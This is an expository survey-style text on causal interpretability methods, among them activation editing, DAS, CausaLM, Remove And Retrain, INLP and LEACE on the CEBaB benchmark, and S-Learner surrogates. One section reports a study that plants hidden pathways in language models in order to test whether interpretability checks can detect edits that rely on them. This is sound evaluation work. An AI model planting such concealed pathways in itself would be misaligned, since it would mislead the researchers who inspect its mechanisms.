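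How much this matters depends on the claim. An investigator who wants to predict a concept's effect can compare the edited model's output with the unedited model's output on a rewritten text, and any distortion from a hidden pathway will show up as error. This comparison can't test whether the model normally uses a certain direction to represent food, because an edit can produce the right output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

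### Comparing edited states with natural ones

Researchers can instead take the new values from real texts. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compares two ways of disrupting the input to Google's Gemma 2 in a task with two possible answers. Random noise led the model to give both answers similar probabilities, while replacing a few words made it switch answers. Real text is the better source, but Grant and colleagues' circle example shows that combining parts of two natural states can still produce an unnatural one.

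Another reply is to measure how far each edited state is from the natural ones and discard any that are too far away. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some edits switched them on. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off again to identify which successful edits had depended on them.

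They also developed a test of the layers after the edit. They rerun the edited model, keeping each later neuron within the range it shows on real texts that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In a stricter version, they first move each layer's activity towards similar natural activity.

The table shows how well each test distinguished genuine successes from those that relied on a planted pathway. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges cover four models and two tasks: choosing a verb form and choosing between "he" and "she".

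| Test | Pathway pushes neurons outside their normal range | Pathway keeps every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Later neurons held within range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Later activity first moved towards natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An edited state's distance from natural states is a weak and often misleading sign of whether the edit's success is genuine. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small edits change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needed larger ones.

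Checking the later layers is much more promising, but the high scores in the middle column overstate how well it works, because those pathways produce exactly the kind of activity the test is designed to detect. The last column is more informative because it covers cases where each neuron looks normal and only the combination is unusual. No test worked for every model and task in those cases.

### Learned directions

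Liu and Chen found that learning the direction, as DAS does, can move an edit away from the model's own way of representing a concept. When they trained DAS on models with the more visible kind of planted pathway, more than half the margin came from that pathway in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. On the verb task, the figure ranged from 0.2% in the smallest model, GPT-2, to 76% in Qwen 2.5. DAS searches for whatever produces the desired output, and a planted shortcut may be easier to find than the real mechanism.

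That does not show how often trained models have such shortcuts naturally. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen also blocked DAS from using the most obvious directions to see whether it would find a hidden pathway instead. In Pythia-6.9B, none of DAS's 2,232 successes under the mildest restriction relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen 2.5, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task relied on them, though some of these may be genuine.

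These figures are reassuring only about pathways in which neurons leave their normal range. The same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those in which neurons stayed within the range.

Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended concept values. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy and its edited states became more natural. But an average of natural states may not be natural itself. In their three-unit network, the average of the two class A states has a score of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

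Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on the more visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned edit can be made to use the model's own mechanism, but they tested the penalty on only one small model. When they also prevented DAS from using the genuine direction, nearly all the remaining successes were still false.

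### Training on the edited states

The most direct solution is to use only edits that put the model in states its training covered. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call only these edits *valid*. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in randomly masked words, so a missing word is a normal input. It also computes its output partly from explicit concept variables, and edits to these have to stay within the values seen in training.

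This answers the objection for the edits that training covered. But separate limits on each concept still allow unfamiliar combinations, which caused the most trouble in Liu and Chen's tests. The approach also does not help with a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. Retraining that classifier to handle edited states would produce a second network, and the investigator would have to show that it works like the first.

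## Retraining a model so that it lacks the concept

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, leaves the explained model's hidden states alone and trains a substitute to forget the concept.

### How CausaLM works

Suppose a BERT classifier predicts the mood of the person described in a sentence, and the investigator wants to know how much the person's gender matters. Gender is then the *treated concept*. The investigator also picks a *control concept*, which might be correlated with gender and has to survive the retraining, such as race. The method has five steps:

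1. Take a fresh copy of BERT and continue training it on its original tasks, which are filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The texts are the classifier's own training texts.
2. At the same time, train a small classifier to read gender from the copy's hidden states, and train the copy to make that classifier fail.
3. Also train a small classifier to read race from the hidden states, and train the copy to help it succeed.
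4. Discard both small classifiers and train a new output head to predict mood.
5. Run the test texts through the old and new models and compare the predictions.

The first three steps share one loss, averaged over n training texts:

L = (1/n) × Σ [ L_words + L_next + L_control − λ L_treated ].

Each term is the error on one task, and λ sets the weight of the forgetting task. Because of the minus sign, the language model lowers its loss when the gender classifier makes more errors, while the classifier still learns to make fewer. Feder and colleagues do this with *gradient reversal*, which flips the sign of the training signal as it passes from the gender classifier back into the language model. They set λ to 1 and let all 12 layers of BERT change.

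For a text x, the estimated effect is N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x)), where φ′ is the retrained language model and N′ is its new head. To get one number for a whole test set, Feder and colleagues add up the absolute changes in class probabilities for each text, then average these sums over all the texts. If the probabilities of three moods go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Because absolute changes cannot cancel out, every difference between the two models' predictions adds to the estimate, whatever its cause.

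### The original experiments

For gender and race, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. One is "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", whose counterpart is about Dan for gender and Nia for race. For a third concept, adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". The forgetting task for adjectives was to guess whether a masked word had been an adjective, and the control task was to label the parts of speech of the other words.

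Each dataset has three versions. The concept barely helps predict the right answer in the balanced version but is useful in the aggressive one. For example, the correlation between gender and mood rises from 0.001 to 0.245. Running the explained model on the counterpart texts gives the true effects.

| Concept | Version | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | – |
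| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | – |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are never off by more than 0.04. The relative error is only 3% to 7% for adjectives, but the estimate for race in the balanced data is more than three times too high.

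The comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence than they seem. A baseline that compares average predictions for texts with and without the concept gave only 0.01 for adjectives in the balanced data. But it averages before taking absolute values, so the increase from "lovely" and the decrease from "awful" cancel out, and the result isn't the same measure as the true effects in the table. INLP's estimates are far too high, which Feder and colleagues suggest is because it doesn't preserve control concepts. Part of its 0.591 may also come from a change of classifier, since they applied INLP to a single vector from BERT with a logistic regression on top, whereas the explained classifier also used the hidden states of the individual words.

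The close match for gender and race is also odd, because CausaLM removes a concept while the true effects come from switching it. Suppose a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.6 for sentences about women and 0.4 for otherwise identical sentences about men. Switching the gender changes the probability by 0.2. A model without information about gender must give both versions the same probability. If half the sentences are about women, a well-trained model of this kind will predict 0.5, only 0.1 away from either original prediction. With any other proportion, the average change is smaller.

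Ideal removal should therefore give at most half the effect of a switch. CausaLM's estimates were 1.1 to 1.5 times the effect of a switch for gender, and from about equal to more than three times for race. If this reasoning holds for these classifiers, roughly half or more of each estimate came from other differences between the two models. Feder and colleagues list the inability to switch a concept as a limitation, but they still treat the match as a success.

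They also checked which information retraining had removed. New classifiers could identify gender or adjectives from the retrained model's hidden states only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by just 2 to 10 points. So the removal was selective, at least for the concepts they tested. We can't tell from these results whether the retrained model uses the remaining information in the same way as the explained model.

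### The missing concept and the new weights

Let x₀ be the text with the concept left out. The estimate then splits into two parts:

N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x)) = [N(φ(x₀)) − N(φ(x))] + [N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x₀))].

The first bracket is the explained model's own response to the missing concept, which the investigator wants to know. The second compares two models given the same information about the review, so it reflects only the change in weights.

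To see how large the second part can be, take a classifier that predicts 3 + 1.5F + 0.5S stars. F stands for food and S for service, and each is 1 if good, −1 if bad and 0 if the review doesn't mention it. Suppose diners' real ratings follow the same formula, and food and service agree in nine reviews out of ten. An investigator retrains the model without access to F but with access to S.

The retrained model can still estimate F from S. Among reviews with a given S, the average F is 0.8S, so the best prediction from service alone is 3 + 0.5S + 1.5 × 0.8S, or 3 + 1.7S. Retraining has therefore raised the weight on service from 0.5 to 1.7.

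| Review | Explained model | Explained model, food left out | Retrained model | Due to missing food | Due to new weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | 5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | −1.5 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Good food, bad service | 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Bad food, good service | 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Bad food, bad service | 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

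Food always changes the explained model's prediction by 1.5 stars. Comparing that model with the retrained one gives an estimate of only 0.3 stars for the common kinds of review, where food and service agree, and 2.7 stars for the rare kinds. The average absolute estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.54 stars, about a third of the true figure. This error occurs even though retraining removed the concept completely and the new model learned exactly what its training rewards.

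Chance also adds to the second part, because two training runs rarely give identical probabilities and an average of absolute differences counts every small discrepancy. This may be why CausaLM reported 0.046 for race in the balanced data, where the true effect was close to zero.

One check is to retrain a third model on the same texts without the forgetting task and measure how much its predictions differ from the original's. Feder and colleagues defined this comparison but published no figures for it. The accuracies they reported barely changed (91.8% against 92.4% in one test for gender), but two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many texts. The check would also miss the problem in the restaurant example, because the third model can still use information about the food, so training would not push it to rely more on the service.

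### The case for retraining

Retraining can avoid a mistake that linear erasure makes. For the classifier that responds only to service, LEACE wrongly attributed a difference of 3.2 stars to food, because removing food also removed most of the service. If CausaLM removes food but keeps service as a control concept, the new model can still predict 3 + 2S, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. Without the control task, the forgetting task would tend to remove service too, because service predicts the food correctly nine times out of ten. A model without either concept could only predict three stars for every review, and food would seem to have an effect of two stars.

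The control task prevents one error by preserving information about service, but this makes the other error possible, since the retrained model in the earlier example used that information to make up for the missing information about food. The control task also conflicts with the forgetting task, because a classifier can guess the food correctly 90% of the time from any hidden state that shows whether the service was good. The original experiments reveal little about how CausaLM handles this conflict, because Feder and colleagues varied the correlation between the treated concept and the label, not the correlation between the treated and control concepts.

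Some concepts can't be separated. Feder and colleagues give the example of a clinical note in which a patient's depression leads the doctor to recommend a treatment. A model can't lose all information about the depression while keeping all information about the recommendation, so the estimate will include the effect depression has through the recommendation.

A retrained model has also learned from the hidden states it works with, so it avoids the unnatural states that in-place edits can create.

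A model *uses* a piece of information if its output would change without it, while information is *available* if some model trained on the data could make predictions from it. The best argument for retraining may be that some people want to know about the new model. A developer deciding whether to build a classifier that ignores gender needs to know how well it could do with the information that remains available, and retraining measures that directly. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data, where the misleading clue no longer worked. Forgetting gender raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.1%, and forgetting a topic associated with one kind of review raised it from 58.4% to 74.2%. Retraining without the forgetting task brought no improvement.

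### Remove And Retrain

Researchers who explain image classifiers face the same choice. *Feature attribution* methods score every pixel by its importance to a prediction. A common test is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much worse the classifier performs. But it may perform worse only because its training data had no images with blanked-out pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images look unfamiliar to it. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, where it was 76.7% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they made the same change to the training images and trained a new network on them, accuracy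 was 63.5%. Most of the loss in the first test therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, which still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

Remove And Retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by training new networks. The method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the investigator replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. The investigator then trains five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

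Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until the 12 useless features were gone.

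The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods and three image collections. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| By an edge detector that ignores the model | 65.9% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.1% |
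| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than a random ranking. The two that did well both make 15 noisy copies of the image and compute the gradients (how sensitive the output is to each pixel) for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

### Whose information does ROAR measure?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions describe a different network from the retrained ones they test, but argue that the test is still meaningful. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it does not, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. They suggest detecting this redundancy by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as they remove more pixels.

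Redundancy is a bigger problem than this suggests, because a model can rely on one of two redundant clues, while a model retrained without that clue can use the other. In the restaurant example, a model retrained without food is off by only 0.3 stars for nine reviews out of ten, so food would look fairly unimportant in a ROAR-style test, even though it matters three times as much as service in the explained model. *GANMEX* (2020) says that deletion without retraining measures a particular model, while ROAR is more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

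*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) argues that the other half of the argument fails too. Its example uses images of two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, labelled with the value of the first pixel. An attribution map may rank either pixel higher, depending on the model it describes. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel and trains a new model on the altered images. The new model can only guess if the first pixel was removed, but it gets every image right if the second was.

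Suppose we replace every map with a fixed one that always ranks the first pixel higher. The fixed map contains no information about any model, but it gets the best possible ROAR score. An accurate map of a model that wrongly relies on the second pixel gets the worst possible score. ROAR gives high scores to maps that identify what predicts the label, even if the explained model doesn't use it.

Real images show a related bias. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks were 62.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.3% accurate when they formed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the scattered pixels that remain reveal much of what is missing, whereas a large hole hides whole parts of the bird.

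Someone can exploit this by blurring attribution maps. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, but it can't add information about the model because it uses only the map. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Some of the gains were small, and the 81 comparisons include maps that never depended on the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar case, in which smoothing one method's maps improved its score to match those of two methods with naturally smooth maps.

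The bias may account for part of ROAR's main result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread across the image. The two top-scoring methods may well find the pixels that matter, but the shape of the regions they remove also improves their scores.

### Alternatives that avoid retraining

The shape of the holes can also reveal what the image shows. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a bird, a retrained network can learn to recognise that outline. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev credit this finding to the 2022 benchmark ROAD, which keeps the original network and fills the holes with estimated values so that the images look less strange. ROAD therefore tests the model that needs explaining and avoids training hundreds of others, but it is still biased towards clumped pixels. When Song and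 colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, the two kinds of blurring improved the score in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's regenerated CCTV inputs also leave the explained model unchanged, but the result depends on the generator. They trained theirs only to reconstruct the original input. When they trained another version to make the altered inputs differ from the originals, the detectors' scores tracked how much each input had changed rather than what had been removed.

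## Erasure in place against retraining on CEBaB

The 2022 conjecture rests mainly on one comparison. INLP, which erases a concept from hidden states, did better on CEBaB than CausaLM, which retrains the language model to forget the concept. Abraham and colleagues discuss this result for one explained model, a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars, and call it representative. The results for three other models, in their appendix, are less consistent.

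| Explained model | INLP: cosine | L2 | Norm difference | CausaLM: cosine | L2 | Norm difference | No effect: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | about 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 | about 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.52 | about 0.67 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | about 0.76 |

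The last column estimates the error of always predicting no effect, using the near-zero predictions of TCAV and, for the LSTM, CausaLM. The other figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

Whether INLP or CausaLM does better depends on both the measure and the model. INLP has the better cosine distance for every model except GPT-2, and the better L2 error for every model except the LSTM. CausaLM has the better norm difference for every model except the LSTM.

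Two of these eight runs look like failures. For the LSTM, CausaLM's cosine distance is 1.00 and its other two errors are equal, as they would be if it predicted almost no effect. The outputs of two separately trained networks would normally differ more than that, so something probably went wrong in the retraining or in the calculation.

For GPT-2, INLP predicted effects of some size, but their direction was no better than random. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested other erasure methods with the same benchmark code and found that LEACE also had a cosine distance of 1.00 for GPT-2, so the problem seems to affect linear erasure on this classifier generally. Both methods gave usable estimates only for BERT and RoBERTa.

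### Very small effects in roughly the right direction

INLP's L2 error for BERT is 0.80, about the same as the error from predicting no effect, yet its cosine distance of 0.59 is among the best of any method. This could happen if INLP predicts effects that are in roughly the right direction but far too small.

The norm difference supports this. The true effects have an average length of about 0.8. If INLP's predicted effects are nearly always shorter than the true ones, a norm difference of 0.73 means that their average length is only about 0.07, less than a tenth of the true size. For RoBERTa they would be even shorter. This is an inference from averages, and Abraham and colleagues do not report the lengths. INLP could instead have overestimated some effects and underestimated others, but large errors of that kind would probably have raised its L2 error above 0.80.

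Rescaling the estimates would not help much. A cosine distance of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. If every pair had that angle, the best rescaling would reduce the L2 error to 0.8 × √(1 − 0.41²), or 0.73, about the same as S-Learner's 0.74.

CausaLM's L2 error is higher than that of predicting no effect, so its estimates must often be fairly large and point the wrong way. Its norm difference is lower than INLP's because larger estimates are closer in length to the true effects, even when their direction is poor.

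### Two and three classes

Abraham and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict three classes (negative, neutral and positive) and two classes (without the neutral reviews).

| Explained model | Classes | INLP: cosine | L2 | Norm difference | CausaLM: cosine | L2 | Norm difference | No effect: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Three | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | about 0.55 |
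| RoBERTa | Three | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | about 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | Three | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.55 | about 0.52 |
| LSTM | Three | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 | about 0.53 |
| BERT | Two | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.56 | about 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | Two | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.60 | about 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Two | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | about 0.29 |
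| LSTM | Two | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | about 0.28 |

The two suspicious patterns recur here, with INLP at 1.00 on cosine for GPT-2 and CausaLM at 1.00 for the LSTM. For BERT and RoBERTa, INLP now wins on all three measures, but its lead in direction shrinks as the number of classes falls. The lead is 0.19 for both models with five classes, 0.07 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa with three, and 0.01 for BERT and 0.02 for RoBERTa with two.

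With two classes, both methods get the direction of the effect wrong about 40% of the time, so INLP is hardly better than CausaLM at identifying whether a change makes a positive prediction more or less likely. INLP's advantage with five classes may come mostly from how it spreads the effect over the ratings.

In each of the 12 combinations of model and task, neither method has a clearly lower L2 error than predicting no effect. INLP usually has a lower error than CausaLM, but neither is reliable for estimating the size and direction of an effect.

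### What the methods were not told

CEBaB measures the effect of changing a concept from one value to another. INLP and CausaLM are not given the new value, whereas Approx and S-Learner are given both the new value and predicted labels for all four concepts. Abraham and colleagues give this as a reason why Approx and S-Learner outperform several other methods, including CausaLM.

Even knowing only the old and new values helps a lot. CONEXP simply compares the average predictions for reviews with the old value and reviews with the new one, so it gives every review the same estimate. For BERT, it scored 0.72 on cosine, 0.82 on L2 and 0.62 on norm difference. It beat CausaLM on all three metrics for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

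Abraham and colleagues say that INLP and CausaLM can estimate well only the changes that end at "unknown". The dataset has 9,768 edit pairs, and 5,927 of them have "unknown" on one side. If the benchmark scores every pair in both directions, only 30% of the changes end at "unknown". Another 30% start there, so the methods have nothing to remove, and the other 39% switch between positive and negative. Gat and colleagues later gave equal weight to 24 kinds of change, only eight of which end at "unknown".

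If a method perfectly predicts how BERT's star rating changes when any mention of food is removed, its predictions will average +1.00 stars for complaints and −0.82 for praise.

| Change in food | True effect | Perfect removal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to unknown | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Positive to unknown | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Negative to positive | +1.90 | +1.00 | 0.90 |
| Positive to negative | −1.90 | −0.82 | 1.08 |
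| Unknown to positive | +0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Unknown to negative | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average error is 0.63 stars, compared with 1.24 for predicting no effect. If L2 errors behave similarly, a perfect removal method would score about 0.4 for BERT, half the error of predicting no effect. INLP and CausaLM score about twice the error of a perfect removal method, so the missing information can't fully explain their poor results.

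Neither method has access to the concept's new value, but this doesn't affect their errors quite equally. When a concept starts at "unknown", neither method can determine whether the true effect is positive or negative, so any predicted effect is likely to add to the L2 error. This favours INLP, whose estimates seem to be very small.

### Was INLP run in place?

Abraham and colleagues describe INLP as intervening on the original model and CausaLM as producing an "entirely new model". But the formula they give for both methods includes a newly trained output head, and they confirm in the appendix that they computed both estimates the same way.

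The appendix does not make clear whether a new head was trained for each erased concept, as the formula requires. It describes training a head to predict the overall rating "for all concepts", over five epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002. This probably means a new head for each concept, but it could refer to the original head, because the original classifiers were fine-tuned at the same learning rate.

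The difference matters because a new head can compensate for what the erasure removed. In the previous section's example, food always changed the classifier's prediction by 1.5 stars. If erasure removes only the food information, the measured effect with the original head is also 1.5 stars. A new head learns to predict the food from the service, so the measured effect is only 0.3 stars for nine out of ten reviews.

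Such compensation could help explain why INLP's estimates seem so small, although CausaLM's new head could compensate too. If Abraham and colleagues retrained the head for INLP, they compared a partly retrained model with a fully retrained one, so neither method was a strict in-place intervention.

### Other differences between the runs

The two methods also remove a concept in different ways, and only CausaLM tries to preserve a control concept. On CEBaB, the control was the concept most strongly correlated with the removed one, so CausaLM did not try to preserve the other two concepts.

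The training settings may also have put CausaLM at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues trained for three epochs and gave its forgetting task a weight of 0.1, whereas the method's inventors had used a weight of 1. They ran INLP for ten rounds, although a classifier could detect the concept no better than chance after four or five. They report no such check for CausaLM, so its language model may not have fully forgotten the concept.

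They also froze the language model and trained only the head of the original classifier in CausaLM's comparison. If the frozen model was BERT before any fine-tuning on reviews, the classifier whose predictions CausaLM subtracts is not the one whose effects the benchmark measures. That mismatch would raise the error even if forgetting worked perfectly. If they froze the fine-tuned BERT, there is no mismatch.

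### A second erasure method loses the advantage

If INLP's advantage came from its close connection to the original model, LEACE should share it, since it also edits that model's hidden states. Guerner and colleagues ran both on the five-star classifiers. They also tested versions that use the concept's new value. These keep the part of the hidden state that the eraser leaves unchanged, add the concept part from other reviews with the new value, and average the resulting predictions. The table also includes CausaLM's scores from the original study.

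| Method | Knows the new value? | BERT: cosine | L2 | Norm difference | RoBERTa: cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | No | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LEACE | No | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | No | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| INLP with new value | Yes | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| LEACE with new value | Yes | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

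LEACE matches CausaLM on direction for BERT but does worse for RoBERTa. The two erasure methods, LEACE and INLP, differ from each other about as much as INLP differs from CausaLM. LEACE has a lower L2 error than CausaLM, but it only matches the error of predicting no effect.

This is the strongest evidence against attributing the 2022 result to staying close to the original model. INLP's better direction seems to come from something specific to INLP, but it isn't clear what, especially since LEACE is usually the more precise eraser.

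Giving both methods the new value improved their results on all three measures for both models. For BERT, it lowered LEACE's cosine distance by 0.19, as much as the original gap between INLP and CausaLM. Abraham and colleagues had suggested that INLP might decisively beat Approx if it could use this information. For BERT, INLP then beat Approx on cosine (0.54 against 0.61) and L2 (0.77 against 0.81), but remained well behind on norm difference (0.61 against 0.44).

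Using a second model does not in itself make an explanation less faithful, either. Wu and colleagues gave a trained substitute the concept's new value and examples of the explained model's responses to changed texts, and the substitute beat the best earlier scores.

### What the comparison supports

On CEBaB, with the settings Abraham and colleagues used, INLP's estimates for the five-star BERT and RoBERTa classifiers had a clearly better direction than CausaLM's. These results give little reason to think retraining caused the difference, because the methods remove information in different ways, their training settings differ, and INLP probably used a new head as well. They give even less reason to prefer INLP in practice, because its L2 error is no better than that of predicting no effect.

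### A comparison that would isolate retraining

A fair test would use the same eraser throughout and vary only how much of the model the investigator retrains.

| | All original weights | New head only | Language model and head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept kept | No change, so the estimate is zero | Change due to a new head | Change due to retraining everything |
| Concept erased | Strict in-place erasure | INLP as Abraham and colleagues probably ran it | Full retraining without the concept |

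Every version would start from the same fine-tuned classifier and train on the same reviews, with the real star ratings as the target. Retraining the language model could move information about the food into directions the eraser does not remove, so the investigator would have to refit the eraser during training. The investigator should then use new probes to confirm that the concept is equally hard to detect in all three versions in the bottom row.

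The test should score only changes to "unknown", which all three versions can estimate. It should also report the average length of the predicted effects and the error from always predicting no effect, so that readers can tell whether a method's error is low only because its estimates are close to zero.

If the error in the bottom row rises from left to right, retraining makes the explanation worse, as the conjecture implies. The top row would show how much new weights change the predictions even when nothing has been erased. If the error falls instead, letting the model adapt to the erased states reduces the error more than changing its weights increases it.

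Repeating the test on training reviews in which food and service are unrelated would help to explain any difference. CEBaB's edited reviews make it possible to assemble such a set. A new head could not guess the food from the service in these reviews, so if such guessing makes retraining inaccurate, most of the extra error should disappear.

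## Surrogates trained to copy the model's outputs

A surrogate learns to reproduce the explained model's outputs, unlike CausaLM's retrained model. Surrogates range from a regression on four concept labels to a complete copy of the explained network. The copies had the lowest errors on CEBaB at the time.

### S-Learner

Statisticians use S-Learner to estimate how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to text classifiers:

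1. Run the explained model on the training reviews and record its outputs.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts those outputs from each review's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise.
3. For a new review, let a separate classifier predict the four labels. Calculate the regression's output for these labels, change one label, calculate it again and subtract.

Suppose the explained model only sorts reviews into positive and negative. The regression gives each review a score z, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score starts at 0.2. Good food adds 1.5 and bad food subtracts 1.8, good service adds 1.0 and bad service subtracts 1.2, and good ambiance adds 0.8. The lobster review praises the food and decor but complains about the waiter, so z = 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 1.3 and the probability is 0.79. With bad food, z is −2.0 and the probability is 0.12, so the estimated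 effect of changing the food from good to bad is −0.67. If the waiter had been friendly, the same change would have lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.55, an effect of −0.42.

Both numbers in the subtraction come from the regression. The calculation uses neither the explained model's actual prediction for the lobster review nor the review's wording. Four concepts with three values each allow 81 combinations of labels, and all reviews with the same combination get the same explanation.

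This crude surrogate did fairly well. For the five-star BERT classifier, its L2 error was 0.74, compared with about 0.80 for predicting no effect. Approx, which runs the explained model on another diner's review, had an error of 0.81. The surrogate also beat predicting no effect for the other three five-star classifiers, but only by 0.03 to 0.07.

One reason is that the regression separates the listed concepts from each other. In the example of the classifier that responds only to service, food and service disagree in one review out of ten. Those reviews are enough for a regression to put all the weight on service, so it avoids LEACE's error of 3.2 stars.

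Abraham and colleagues compare S-Learner to LIME, a widely used method that also fits a simple model to a complicated one's outputs. For each input, LIME makes many altered copies, usually by deleting words, and fits a new linear model to the outputs on those copies. S-Learner fits one regression to all the reviews, using concepts instead of words as inputs.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

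S-Learner can only separate concepts that have been labelled. If nobody had labelled service, a regression for the service-only classifier would give food a weight of 1.6, because food is the best available clue to service. Changing the food from good to bad would seem to lower the rating by 3.2 stars. Real reviews also mention prices and waiting times, which CEBaB does not label.

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to make up for missing concepts with *pseudo-concepts* from a language model's hidden states. Let C be a table of the listed concept values, with one row per review, and H a table of numbers computed from the same reviews' hidden states. The pseudo-concepts are

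H − C(CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH,

which is the part of H that the listed concepts cannot predict linearly. A linear model then predicts the explained model's output from the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

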